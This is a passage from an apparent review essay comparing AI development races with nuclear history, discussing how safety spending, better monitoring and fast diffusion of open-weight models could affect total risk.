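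Stafford and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, modelled a technology race and found that spending on safety can increase the total risk if it leads developers to release less mature systems sooner. This resembles Sagan's warning that safer weapons might encourage a state to keep them on high alert. Better monitoring of AI could also increase the total risk if companies treated it as permission to run more dangerous tests. Establishing whether they do requires evidence of how companies behave, which a model of a race cannot provide.

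Time is the biggest difference from the nuclear cases. Even with Fuchs's documents, the Soviet Union needed four years to build a bomb. Toby Ord, another researcher in Hatz's review, uses the wartime bomb project to argue that secrets will leak and rivals will stay close behind, which leaves a leading developer little time for safety work. A company that downloads an open-weight model has even less time to learn, because it can run the model the same day if it has enough computers.
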